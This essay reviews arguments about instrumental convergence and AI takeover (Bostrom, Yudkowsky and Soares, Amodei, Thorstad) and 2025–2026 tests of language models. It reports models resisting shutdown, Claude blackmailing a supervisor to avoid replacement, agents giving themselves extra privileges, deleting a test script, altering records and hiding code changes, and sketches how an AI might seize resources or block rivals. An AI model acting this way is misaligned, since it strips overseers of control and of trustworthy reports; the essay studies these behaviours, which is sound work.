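Bostrom argues that an AI with advanced technology could find uses for matter and energy beyond simply running its own mind. It could run faster and for longer, create new minds, make backups or build defences. People often accumulate wealth far beyond their physical needs, and Bostrom attributes much of this to a desire for status, friends, mates and influence. He calls it entirely unwarranted to infer that an AI with no social life would be content with just enough computing power to run its mind.

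An agent could have uses for distant resources even if its goals were local. Bostrom argues that an AI that cared only about its home planet could still use material from other star systems to defend the planet and to build computers that worked out how to arrange it better. The benefit of each addition would fall steeply, but so would the effort needed to obtain it.

Impatience might not stop the expansion either. An agent that discounts the future heavily places almost no value today on resources it would obtain in 100 million years, but Bostrom points out that it also places almost no value on the resources it would use to launch a probe then. If the launch would use 1 unit of resources and soon bring in 3, the agent should plan to launch the probe. A very impatient agent might still refuse if the 3 units took centuries to arrive.

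Tarsney connects resources with his interiority condition, under which every agent with a preference among the outcomes chooses the more powerful position. Money, energy and computing power fit this condition if they make an agent more effective at whatever it tries to do. He calls this connection more tenuous than those for survival and information, because supposing that a resource helps with *any* end takes quite a bit of idealisation. For example, money doesn't help a hermit who wants to own nothing. The result also leaves out the work and conflict involved in getting more resources, which was one of Sharadin's objections.

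For an agent whose goals are unknown and which has nothing close to absolute power, the five subgoals compare roughly as follows:

| Subgoal | Goals it serves | Conditions | Usual costs | Support for usefulness | Support for pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Most goals that need the agent's future work | No copy or successor would do the work as well | Conflict with people who want to switch it off | Strong | Moderate; depends on its other goals and the risks of resisting |
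| Goal preservation | Most goals that need future work, by this agent or its copies | The agent judges the future by its present values | Lost deals, storage, conflict over correction | Strong | Disputed; good for standard expected utility maximisers |
| Cognitive enhancement | Goals that depend on difficult decisions | What the agent learns could change what it does | Time, processing, loss of useful ignorance | Strong for free information, moderate otherwise | Moderate for cheap information, weak for costly enhancement |
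| Better technology | Goals that involve a lot of production or computation | The agent will use it for long enough | Development, learning, integration | Moderate | Weak without a long period of use |
| Resource acquisition | Most goals in moderate amounts; mainly open-ended ones in extreme amounts | Acquisition is cheap and rivals are few | Effort, delay, retaliation | Strong for moderate amounts, weaker for extreme ones | Moderate for cheap resources, weak for extreme amounts |

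## From ordinary resource-seeking to disempowering humans, 2025–2026

A company can acquire resources, for example by renting a second data centre, without disempowering anyone. An AI system would threaten everyone only if it took vastly more resources than that, or took things people cannot live without. Neither the usefulness claim nor the pursuit claim implies that it would do either, so an argument for catastrophe needs a further reason to think that AI systems would.

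### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the Arbital entry, and Nate Soares gave the boldest such argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes their claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, lists three explicit premises: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this is doomed. Instrumental convergence supports the second premise.

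In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have a hundred, ten thousand or even ten million strange preferences, which today's developers could hardly predict or shape. They think it would not hate people, but keeping them happy, alive and free would not be the best way to satisfy any of those preferences.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues that an AI's preferences would have no limit overall. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile it. Their desire to improve the world is harder to satisfy, and someone with even one insatiable desire always wants more. An AI would likewise keep wanting more resources if it had just one preference that they could always satisfy a little better. Even a modest goal might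 be enough, since an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep spending energy on checking the colour and defending the car from anyone who might paint it blue.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier a system's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one can never be fully satisfied. If each preference independently has a 1% chance of being insatiable, a system with ten preferences has about a 10% chance of having at least one insatiable preference. The chance rises to 63% with a hundred preferences and to nearly 100% with a thousand.

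Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the system will pursue more matter and energy, survival, better technology and freedom from competitors, since all of these would help satisfy such a preference. They expect it to prefer plans that are reliable, quick and leave few decisions to anyone else. A plan that takes a week, for example, leaves less time for accidents than one that takes a century. The system would also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence, which might destroy it or force it to share the universe. Because people control when that threat arrives, even a young system might have reason to act before it was ready.

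In the last step, the system takes what people need. It can take the Earth as well as the rest of the universe. The Listener describes some of the ways the book imagines this ending, such as a superintelligence that boils away the oceans by using them as coolant, or surrounds the sun with machines that capture all its light. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said more cautiously that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

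| Step | Claim it uses |
|---|---|
| Training gives the system many goals that nobody intended | None; a premise about training |
| At least one goal can always benefit from more resources | None; a premise about the form of the goals |
| Resources, survival and a lack of rivals would help with that goal | Usefulness claim |
| The system tries to get them | Pursuit claim |
| It takes even what people need, because it has no strong enough reason not to | Catastrophic pursuit claim |
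| It succeeds | None; a premise about capability |

### How much one insatiable goal explains

An agent with an insatiable goal always prefers more resources, other things equal, but it might not accept much risk to get them. If it can satisfy nearly all of its preferences by cooperating, it is in the same position as the AI that is 99.9% sure it has made its one paperclip, and should attempt a takeover only if it is almost certain to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a superintelligence would be almost certain to succeed, but then their argument depends on takeover being easy.

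*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the same comparison to recommend a policy. Some of the preferences that AI systems acquire by accident, such as a desire for high reward, may take few resources to satisfy. Refusing to satisfy them would needlessly turn a cooperative system into an opponent. The paper suggests that developers consider satisfying these preferences as long as they haven't caught the system behaving dangerously and satisfying them doesn't make it less useful or risk making it more ambitious. This wouldn't remove an insatiable goal, but it could make cooperation more attractive to an AI that had one.

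Even an AI that was certain to succeed could spare people if it cared about them slightly more than about the resources they use. Those resources would be a tiny share of what an AI with the whole solar system at its disposal had. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that valued energy in proportion to its quantity would give up less than a billionth of its supply by leaving that light alone. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the AI would lose little by doing this, but they think it would need a reason to do it and expect it to have none.

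A superintelligence would also have to give up much more to spare people at the beginning. It would have no factories in space yet, so its first mines and power stations would have to be on Earth. Leaving people their land and metals could then delay everything else it wanted to do. The comparison with sunlight is therefore of little use for judging the period when people would be in the most danger.

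### A slight concern for people

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI acquires a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. They think people would probably still not get a good future, because there are so many ways to interpret the preference. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

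An AI's other preferences could also distort its liking for people. People who love nature would still rid it of some parasites if they could, and an AI that liked people might likewise want to alter them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples as illustrations, not predictions, to show that a system has to care about people in precisely the right way. They consider good behaviour in training weak evidence of such care, because a system could act kindly 95% of the time without having mostly kind motives.

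This argument is in some tension with the one about insatiable goals. If a system with ten million preferences is likely to have at least one that is insatiable, it may also be likely to have at least one that protects people. Even if each preference had only a one-in-a-million chance of protecting people, the system would have ten such preferences on average. Yudkowsky and Soares need the chance to be far smaller than that, or the AI's other preferences to undermine that protection, but they give no estimate. Their illustrations also support a claim about disempowerment better than they support their title, since people are still alive in several of them.

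A developer might instead try to build a system that does only as much as a task requires. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a lazy AI could still build a more ambitious one, just as a lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant might do so and never work again. This is a good objection to relying on low effort alone, because an agent that wants to save itself effort may not care how much trouble it causes others.

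They also predict that training against excessive effort would produce only a superficial change, which would disappear as the system became more capable and modified itself. They argue that planning that pushes as hard as it can towards a result is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little and then stops, and say research on the problem has repeatedly shown this. But the prediction is about systems that don't yet exist, and it conflicts with Grace's view that a system can be useful without being anything like a maximiser. They also think companies wouldn't want lazy AI because it would be less profitable, a claim Grace had also given reasons to doubt.

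### Amodei's more moderate version

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what powerful AI could do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he compares it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but he disagrees with them about how confidently anyone can predict that it would. Kahn's *Fortune* article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026), recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings, but the warnings contain a careful criticism of the pursuit claim.

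Amodei describes a version of the convergence argument based on training. Developers train a system to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs, and gaining power helps with all of these tasks. The system generalises from this and develops either a direct tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning that leads it to seek power whenever it has a task. It then treats the real world as another task. In Bostrom's argument, an intelligent agent instead works out for itself that power would help. The training version also requires tasks that offer some power worth having. A system that fixes one program in a sealed test environment has little to gain except perhaps more time.

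Amodei objects that people have mistaken this vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says that those who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories turn out to be wrong, especially stories about how behaviour will generalise from millions of training environments. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions of both disaster and safety, as Amodei accepts. He also rejects the view that AI systems can't do anything dangerous unless somebody asks them to, because researchers have already seen them deceive people and cheat.

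Amodei thinks the argument's most important hidden assumption is that an AI has a single, coherent, narrow goal and cares only about achieving it. He says Anthropic's researchers have found something much more complicated. Language models absorb many humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

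Amodei's complaint about single goals doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect an AI to have millions of preferences and think the variety makes matters worse. His point about methods challenges them more. A system that has learned to ask permission before spending money has a preference about how it acts, and it may keep to that preference even when spending without permission would get better results. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this restraint to fail as the system became more intelligent. Amodei is fairly optimistic that training a model's character will carry over to new situations, but says there is no way to know for sure.

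The version of the danger that Amodei accepts starts from AI systems being unpredictable and developing many strange behaviours. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals. It might believe that it is in a video game where the aim is to defeat every other player. Amodei says these cases aren't exactly power-seeking. An AI could also seek power because it has the personality of an evil mastermind and enjoys the role, regardless of what evil masterminds are trying to achieve.

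This version does not require the pursuit claim, because the destructive aim comes from an accident of training. Convergence could still make the accident worse, because an AI that had decided to exterminate humanity for moral reasons would have an instrumental reason to survive, gather resources and hide its plans until it was ready.

The likelihood of such a disaster depends on the two fractions. Suppose training leaves a system with a thousand strange tendencies. If one in a hundred is persistent, and one in a hundred of those is destructive, the expected number of dangerous tendencies is 0.1. If both fractions are one in ten, it is 10. Amodei gives no figures. He says the risk is real and measurable, but denies that misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles".

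### Thorstad's case against slight misalignment

In June 2026, Thorstad criticised the catastrophic pursuit claim. He wrote that money would help him with many of his goals and he is glad to earn a salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek permanent control over all of humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most would find it unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

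Defenders of the strong claim often reply that an AI system will be misaligned and so won't share these scruples. Thorstad divides this reply into two premises, that people will deploy many misaligned systems and that such systems would probably pursue some things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the first premise is easy to accept only if misalignment can be slight, while the second requires much more severe misalignment. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned, but no one would expect it to overthrow governments.

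Thorstad describes two faults that would be severe enough to lead an agent to disempower humans. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent considers human disempowerment far less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the badness of disempowering humans.

But a seemingly slight fault in an agent's preferences can lead to swamping if the value of something keeps adding up, just as enough extra paperclips can outweigh a finite aversion to seizing power. Suppose an agent gives 1 point to every cup of green tea that somebody drinks and −1 trillion to disempowering humanity. If disempowering humanity let it make eight billion people drink three extra cups a day, it would gain 24 billion points a day and pass a trillion in six weeks. A low enough ceiling on the total value of tea would prevent this, and so would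 counting disempowerment as a new loss of a trillion points every day. The form of an agent's preferences can therefore matter more than the size of any one error. This helps Yudkowsky and Soares's case, but they still need to show that training tends to produce preferences of the dangerous form.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect severe misalignment. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Second, a goal may generalise badly. An agent that learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Third, faulty goals may be hard to detect, partly because the system might hide them.

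Thorstad accepts that all of this will happen to some extent, but denies that the examples show anything close to the severity required. Many involve very simple systems, and he expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as training covers more kinds of situation. Language models also understand moral reasons and people's instructions much better than an agent with a single hard-coded reward does. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

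A model can understand a value without holding it, just as a con man must understand honesty to exploit it. GPT-4o's answer counts against the version of Russell's story in which a machine takes its instructions too literally, but not against a version in which the machine understands exactly what people meant and has different goals. A model's description of what it would do is also weak evidence of what it will do when it has the chance.

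A further weakness of Thorstad's second test is that GPT-4o already had the right objective when it answered. He asked it whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it replied that this would be a poor strategy because the game rewarded opened chests. The agent in the original experiment went wrong because it had learned a different objective, and GPT-4o's answer can't show whether it would do the same.

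Thorstad's evidence is stronger as evidence of what training can achieve, because a developer can more easily reward a system for acting on a value the system already understands. Anthropic tries something like this with a document of values that its model Claude uses in training. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people could in principle build an AI that is motivated to do what they mean, without listing every human value, but they don't think anyone can do it with systems that developers grow by training and can't properly inspect. The disagreement here is more about whether training can make AI systems care about what people want than about whether the systems will understand it.

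### When one agent's power is another's loss

Even an agent that seeks a lot of power need not take it from people. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three things that "power" can mean:

- **Resource control** is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour.
- **Goal robustness** is being in a good position to achieve a particular goal whatever happens.
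- **Goal-agnostic power** is being in a position that an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal would expect to be useful.

Levinstein and Rushing argue that an AI with a distant goal will usually seek goal robustness, the power to reach its goal even if something goes wrong. A traveller with money for a taxi, for example, can still reach the airport if the bus breaks down. It is much less clear whether the AI will also seek control of what people need. Someone who wants a hundred thousand Twitter followers could become famous, pay people, write scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to follow him. The best method depends on what he can already do. Some goals might also require control of something that doesn't affect humanity's fate, such as one of Jupiter's moons.

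Levinstein and Rushing think a takeover could be among an AI's best options if it saw people, or another AI they might build, as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. It might also kill people as a side effect of something else. But an AI without a body might want people around to trade with, and its dependence on electricity and the internet could make a takeover harder than the alternatives. They put the probability that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%. This is a personal estimate rather than a calculation from a model, and it reflects their uncertainty about the system's goals and methods.

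Tarsney's definitions measure only what a single agent can bring about, so they don't settle when one agent's power reduces another's. If a robot and its owner each have a lamp, better controls for the robot's lamp take nothing from the owner. If the robot learns tomorrow's weather, it gains useful information and she can still do everything she could before. But if they share one lamp, giving the robot more control over it may leave her with less.

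For a shared lamp, there is a simple limit. Let a be the probability of red that the robot can guarantee whatever its owner does, and let b be the probability of green that she can guarantee whatever the robot does. The lamp cannot be both colours, so:

a + b ≤ 1

If the robot can guarantee red with a probability of 97%, its owner can guarantee green with a probability of at most 3%. If the robot can guarantee red with a probability of only 30%, the limit for its owner rises to 70%. Two agents can therefore both have moderate power over the same things, but they can't both have near-absolute power. Tarsney found that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, which is also when its success would leave others with the least control.

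The owner would lose control even if the robot liked green and always gave her what she wanted. Whether that would be a disaster depends on what disempowerment means. According to Thorstad, Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment that arguments about AI might use, and he argues that many forms could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. People might be unable to win a war against AI systems, even if no such war ever happens. They might leave most large decisions to AI and live well. Or they might lose the land and energy they need to survive.

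An argument can greatly exaggerate the risk if it changes the meaning of "disempowerment" halfway through. For his last two premises, Carlsmith gives a 40% chance of disempowerment and a 95% chance that it would be a catastrophe, or 38% for both. Suppose that a weaker kind of disempowerment is 80% likely but has only a 30% chance of being a catastrophe. The combined figure is then 24%. Using the 80% from the weaker meaning with the 95% from the stronger one would give 76%.

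### Crowding people out

The best defence of the catastrophic pursuit claim may be that an AI system could disempower humanity without wanting anything like world domination. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position relative to such a system to that of chimpanzees relative to people. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. People destroy their habitat to get land and wood. People have plenty of space elsewhere, but they can use that land and the chimpanzees' land too.

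This comparison answers part of Thorstad's argument. Scruples can stop a bank robber because he knows he is robbing a bank, but someone making an ordinary purchase, such as a table made of tropical wood, may never learn what happened to the forest. An AI with roughly human scruples might refuse to seize a power station yet place millions of orders that together left people short of electricity. Thorstad could reply that a superintelligence would foresee the total effect much better than a furniture buyer does, and that it would have learned its values from human writing, in which human welfare matters far more than the welfare of chimpanzees.

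What counts as a modest amount also depends on what a system can do. A system that could obtain ten thousand times as much energy as humanity uses, but sought only a thousandth of that, would still seek ten times what humanity uses. Demand could also start small. Suppose AI-run industry uses 1% of the world's electricity and doubles its use every year. It will need the entire supply within seven years if supply stays constant, but its share will stay at 1% if supply also doubles every year. The danger therefore comes from growth that outpaces the supply of things people need, so an AI that grew mostly in space might never cause a shortage on Earth.

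Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a system that could be fully satisfied would be dangerous. It might want a whole solar system, see people as competitors for the one it wanted, or fear that people would build a rival. The fear of a rival applies even to systems with modest goals, since a rival could threaten a single factory. But it gives the system a reason to stop people from building rivals, which is a narrower aim than removing them from power altogether. The system could perhaps do this by outcompeting other developers or persuading governments to ban new projects. Whether it would choose a more violent method depends on its chances of success and on what it objects to, as with any other attempt to gain power.

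If the process were gradual, people would also have time to respond, and unlike chimpanzees they can pass laws, own land and switch off machines. Owners and governments could ration electricity, tax machines or refuse to connect a new data centre, though some might prefer not to because they were profiting from the growth. Amodei doubts that people could rely on well-behaved AI systems to restrain the others. Companies share many training methods and may build their systems from a small number of base models, so the systems could all fail in the same way. Some technologies may also favour attackers, in which case a few misaligned systems could do great harm even if most were trustworthy.

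### What each side would have to show

Defending the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires showing that training tends to leave a system with at least one unlimited goal and too little of the right kind of concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares support the first point with a general argument about messy goals, and the second mostly by listing ways in which concern could go wrong. Such a list proves that a good outcome isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that good outcomes are rare when developers are trying to produce them.

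Someone who relies on crowding out can assume much less about motives, because even a system with limited appetites and some kindness could still be dangerous if it were powerful enough. But they need more empirical evidence, because they have to show that AI systems' use of land, energy or materials will grow faster than people can expand the supply, and that nobody will limit it in time.

Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments for the catastrophic pursuit claim fail, so he doesn't have to show that AI systems will be safe. A critic who wants to conclude that they will be safe would have to show that a model that can explain why giving people tumours is wrong would also act on that understanding when nobody was checking, and keep doing so as it gained options that its training never covered. The model would also have to care about harms that no single action causes. Giving a model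 a chance to take money when it believes nobody will notice is a better test of what it cares about than asking whether it would rob a bank, which tests its understanding.

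## Tests of the pursuit claim on language models, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers gave language models chances to avoid shutdown, take access they didn't need and deceive the people in charge. Each of the main tests covers part of the pursuit claim, and some also detect behaviour that has little to do with instrumental reasons.

### What a test would need

The pursuit claim is about agents with a wide range of goals, so a test should give a model many different goals and the same opportunity to gain power with each. Suppose a model is given 100 tasks and could take computing time that belongs to another team in each one. The extra time would help with 50 of the tasks and make no difference to the other 50. If the model takes it in 20 of the tasks where it helps and in only one of the others, it is probably doing so because the time is useful. If it takes the time in 20 of each, something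 else explains the behaviour, such as a habit from training.

Taking the time should also have a real drawback, such as breaking a rule or putting the task at risk. Otherwise the test shows only that the model prefers more to less when it gives up nothing. Researchers should record what the model does, not just what it says it would do.

How far a result should move someone's estimate depends on how much more likely the result is if the pursuit claim is true than if it is false:

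odds after = odds before × P(result if true) / P(result if false)

Someone who gives the claim a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. A result twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%. A result equally likely either way should leave the odds unchanged, even if it looks alarming.

### What models write about imagined situations

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues released in 2025, evaluates models' written responses. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) describes its 76 tasks as covering six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference, learns that influential sceptics plan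 to attend, and has to describe its plan, including any steps that people might not notice. In another, the model manages a three-person team. One member falls ill, and the model has to report to a boss who may replace it if the project looks likely to fail.

A second AI model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. The tested model's instrumental rate is the share of its answers that score 0.5 or more. The tasks vary the goal, but they offer no actual power. Writing a false report to the boss is at least close to a real act of deception. The conference task, however, includes a direct question about whether the model would consider subtle approaches, so a model that suggests some may only be answering the question.

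He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, makes it more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Alparslan and colleagues studied the same question in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released versions saved at many points in its training. The developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and finally used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. Alparslan and colleagues gave the same 76 tasks to 16 of these versions.

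| Version | Positives out of 76 | Instrumental rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 450 | 27 | 35.5% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the rate rises early in reinforcement learning and then falls. Their evidence for the fall is better than for the rise. Most of the increase came from preference training, before reinforcement learning began. Across the nine versions from step 50 to step 450, the average rate is 38.0%, almost exactly what it was after preference training. The peak at step 200 is only six tasks higher, and the versions on either side scored 34.2% and 38.2%, so the peak may be due to chance.

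Between the imitation stage and the final version, 13 tasks changed from positive to negative and three changed the other way. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. A larger model from the same family showed a similar fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last versions.

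The exact rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o scored the answers, and when Gemini 2.0 Flash scored them again, the two agreed on 69% of cases on average. Agreement was 88% for the final version but only 55% at step 200, close to the 50% or so expected from random scoring. Alparslan and colleagues also limited the length of every answer. If later versions of the model reasoned for longer, some of their answers may have reached the limit before stating a plan, which would lower their scores.

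The study counts against the view that any training for success makes a model express more instrumental reasoning, but it provides little evidence about training on tasks where power would help. A model can't solve an equation more accurately by acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, so rewarding correct solutions does not reinforce either behavior. Because the study measures only what models write, it should lower confidence in the pursuit claim slightly for models trained this way and hardly at all for agents trained to run businesses.

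### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would resist being shut down. As Thorstad describes the experiment, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

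An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Specifying that the models should comply even if shutdown interrupted their work left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining that running the command again would let the shutdown happen. The models still complied when the researchers said that a more capable system would replace them.

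In another version of the DeepMind experiment, the models received the shutdown request only after submitting their answers, and they complied every time. This is good evidence that the original behaviour did not come from a general wish to stay on. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because the thesis does not require such a wish. A model that resists shutdown only while it has problems left to solve is behaving like Russell's coffee robot, which has a reason to survive only until it delivers the coffee.

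A less worrying explanation is that the models misread the situation. Their instructions conflicted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning often suggested that the warning might be part of the puzzle. A model that read the warning this way might look for a way around it. The fall in resistance under clearer instructions is consistent with this explanation, but those instructions may instead have given the models a reason to comply that outweighed their reason to finish.

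The experiment supports the usefulness claim, since some models acted as though staying on would help them finish. It gives the pursuit claim modest support when instructions are unclear. It also shows that a sentence or two of instruction can outweigh the incentive to stay on in most of these models. Developers can rely on such instructions only for problems they have foreseen, and an instruction about shutdown may do nothing to stop a model from copying itself or taking someone's password.

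Thorstad argues that results like these give little support to the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown when they were about to cause a catastrophe. Nobody would have been significantly harmed if the models had finished their maths problems. The experiment also used only one kind of task, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained once the instructions were clear. The results should therefore barely change estimates of how likely AI systems are to pursue instrumental goals to the point of catastrophe.

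### Blackmail and replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025), tested a more harmful form of resistance. In the scenario that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

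In another version of the experiment, Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal and described a replacement system with the same goals as the current one. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. This result is more alarming in one way, because the behaviour persisted without a conflict between the model's goals and the company's. But it is weaker evidence of *instrumental* pursuit, because a model gains little for its goals by surviving if its successor would do the same work at least as well.

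Some models wrote that they could not verify the replacement's goals, which would restore an instrumental reason to resist. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, without connecting it to any other goal. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic believes the original cause of the behavior was internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. If so, the models were acting out a role they had learned, much as in Amodei's account of personas. Such a model could be dangerous even if the pursuit claim were false.

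Later models did much better on the same evaluation. According to heise, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score, with no blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a reason to be cautious about such scores. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from those scenarios.

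Anthropic obtained the same improvement by training on examples in which the AI gives difficult advice about an ethical dilemma it does not face itself. The examples required about one twenty-eighth as much training data, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. This result is more encouraging than a low score on familiar tests because the model applied what it had learned to a different kind of situation.

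In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic searched a wide range of simulated workplaces and found new failures, including agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Researchers looking for failures will find more than a random sample would contain, so these examples do not show how common failures are. But because other failures exist, the disappearance of blackmail from one evaluation should make blackmail seem much less likely and the pursuit claim only somewhat less likely.

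### Ordinary work on a computer system

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models routine jobs on an isolated Linux computer, such as configuring remote login or creating a user account. These jobs differ from blackmail scenarios, which give a model few options and an obvious temptation. Each run had ten jobs in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per job. Azarm and colleagues counted an action as power-seeking if it went beyond what the job required, for example if a model created the requested account and also gave itself extra privileges.

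An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 completed jobs, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. The corrected rates by model ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases were probably mistakes, because it could see the names of upcoming jobs and sometimes guessed what one involved and started on it without instructions.

Azarm and colleagues also tested whether a threat would bring out self-preservation. In half of the runs, they told the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Separately, in half of the runs, they said that they would review its work for shortcuts. Before correction, the four combinations gave these results:

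| Condition | Flagged jobs out of 700 |
|---|---|
| Neither message | 14 |
| Threat of termination | 7 |
| Notice of review | 15 |
| Both | 15 |

The threat did not increase power-seeking overall, but it changed how Claude Opus 4.6 behaved. When its pass rate fell below 70%, the model often went back to repair jobs it had failed earlier, and wrote openly that it was doing so to get above the threshold. Azarm and colleagues classify this as self-preservation. It is a good example of harmlessly pursuing a convergent subgoal, since the model tried to survive by doing more of its work properly.

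Some models also refused genuine security alerts that told them to abandon a job. Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, saying that someone might have stolen the verification code, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded the refusals separately from power-seeking. A stricter reader might count them as resistance to oversight, which would make the overall results much worse. But the models said they doubted who had sent the message, and an agent that obeys anyone who claims to be in charge is also unsafe.

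The low rate of power-seeking counts against the pursuit claim only if power would have been useful. Azarm and colleagues chose jobs in which they thought it would offer some advantage, but the models already had extensive permissions and little time to use additional ones. In one example, the model adds its own public key to the main administrator account while configuring remote login. The key would help the model return later but would not help it finish the job.

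Suppose a rate this low had a 90% chance of occurring if the pursuit claim were false, and still a 60% chance if it were true, because power was of so little use here. Someone who had given the claim a 50% chance should then lower that to 40%. These figures are invented, but a drop of roughly that size seems reasonable. A low rate among agents that had months to benefit from extra access would justify a much larger drop.

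There is also some evidence that models overreach more when legitimate methods fail. Azarm and colleagues found power-seeking in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Gemini's mistakes may explain part of this difference. Other models cheated on the tests instead. After 15 turns of trying to configure a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that would have tested its work. Grok 4 Fast gave up after four or five turns on difficult jobs and never cheated in this way, though it completed fewer jobs than most other models.

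The experiment's other limits make small differences hard to interpret. The jobs always came in the same order, a single model did the judging, and people checked only a sample of the cases it labelled harmless. In a separate trial, the judge flagged all 40 runs in which Azarm and colleagues had explicitly told a model to seek power. This shows that it could recognise blatant cases, but it might still miss subtle ones.

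### Agents outside the staged tests

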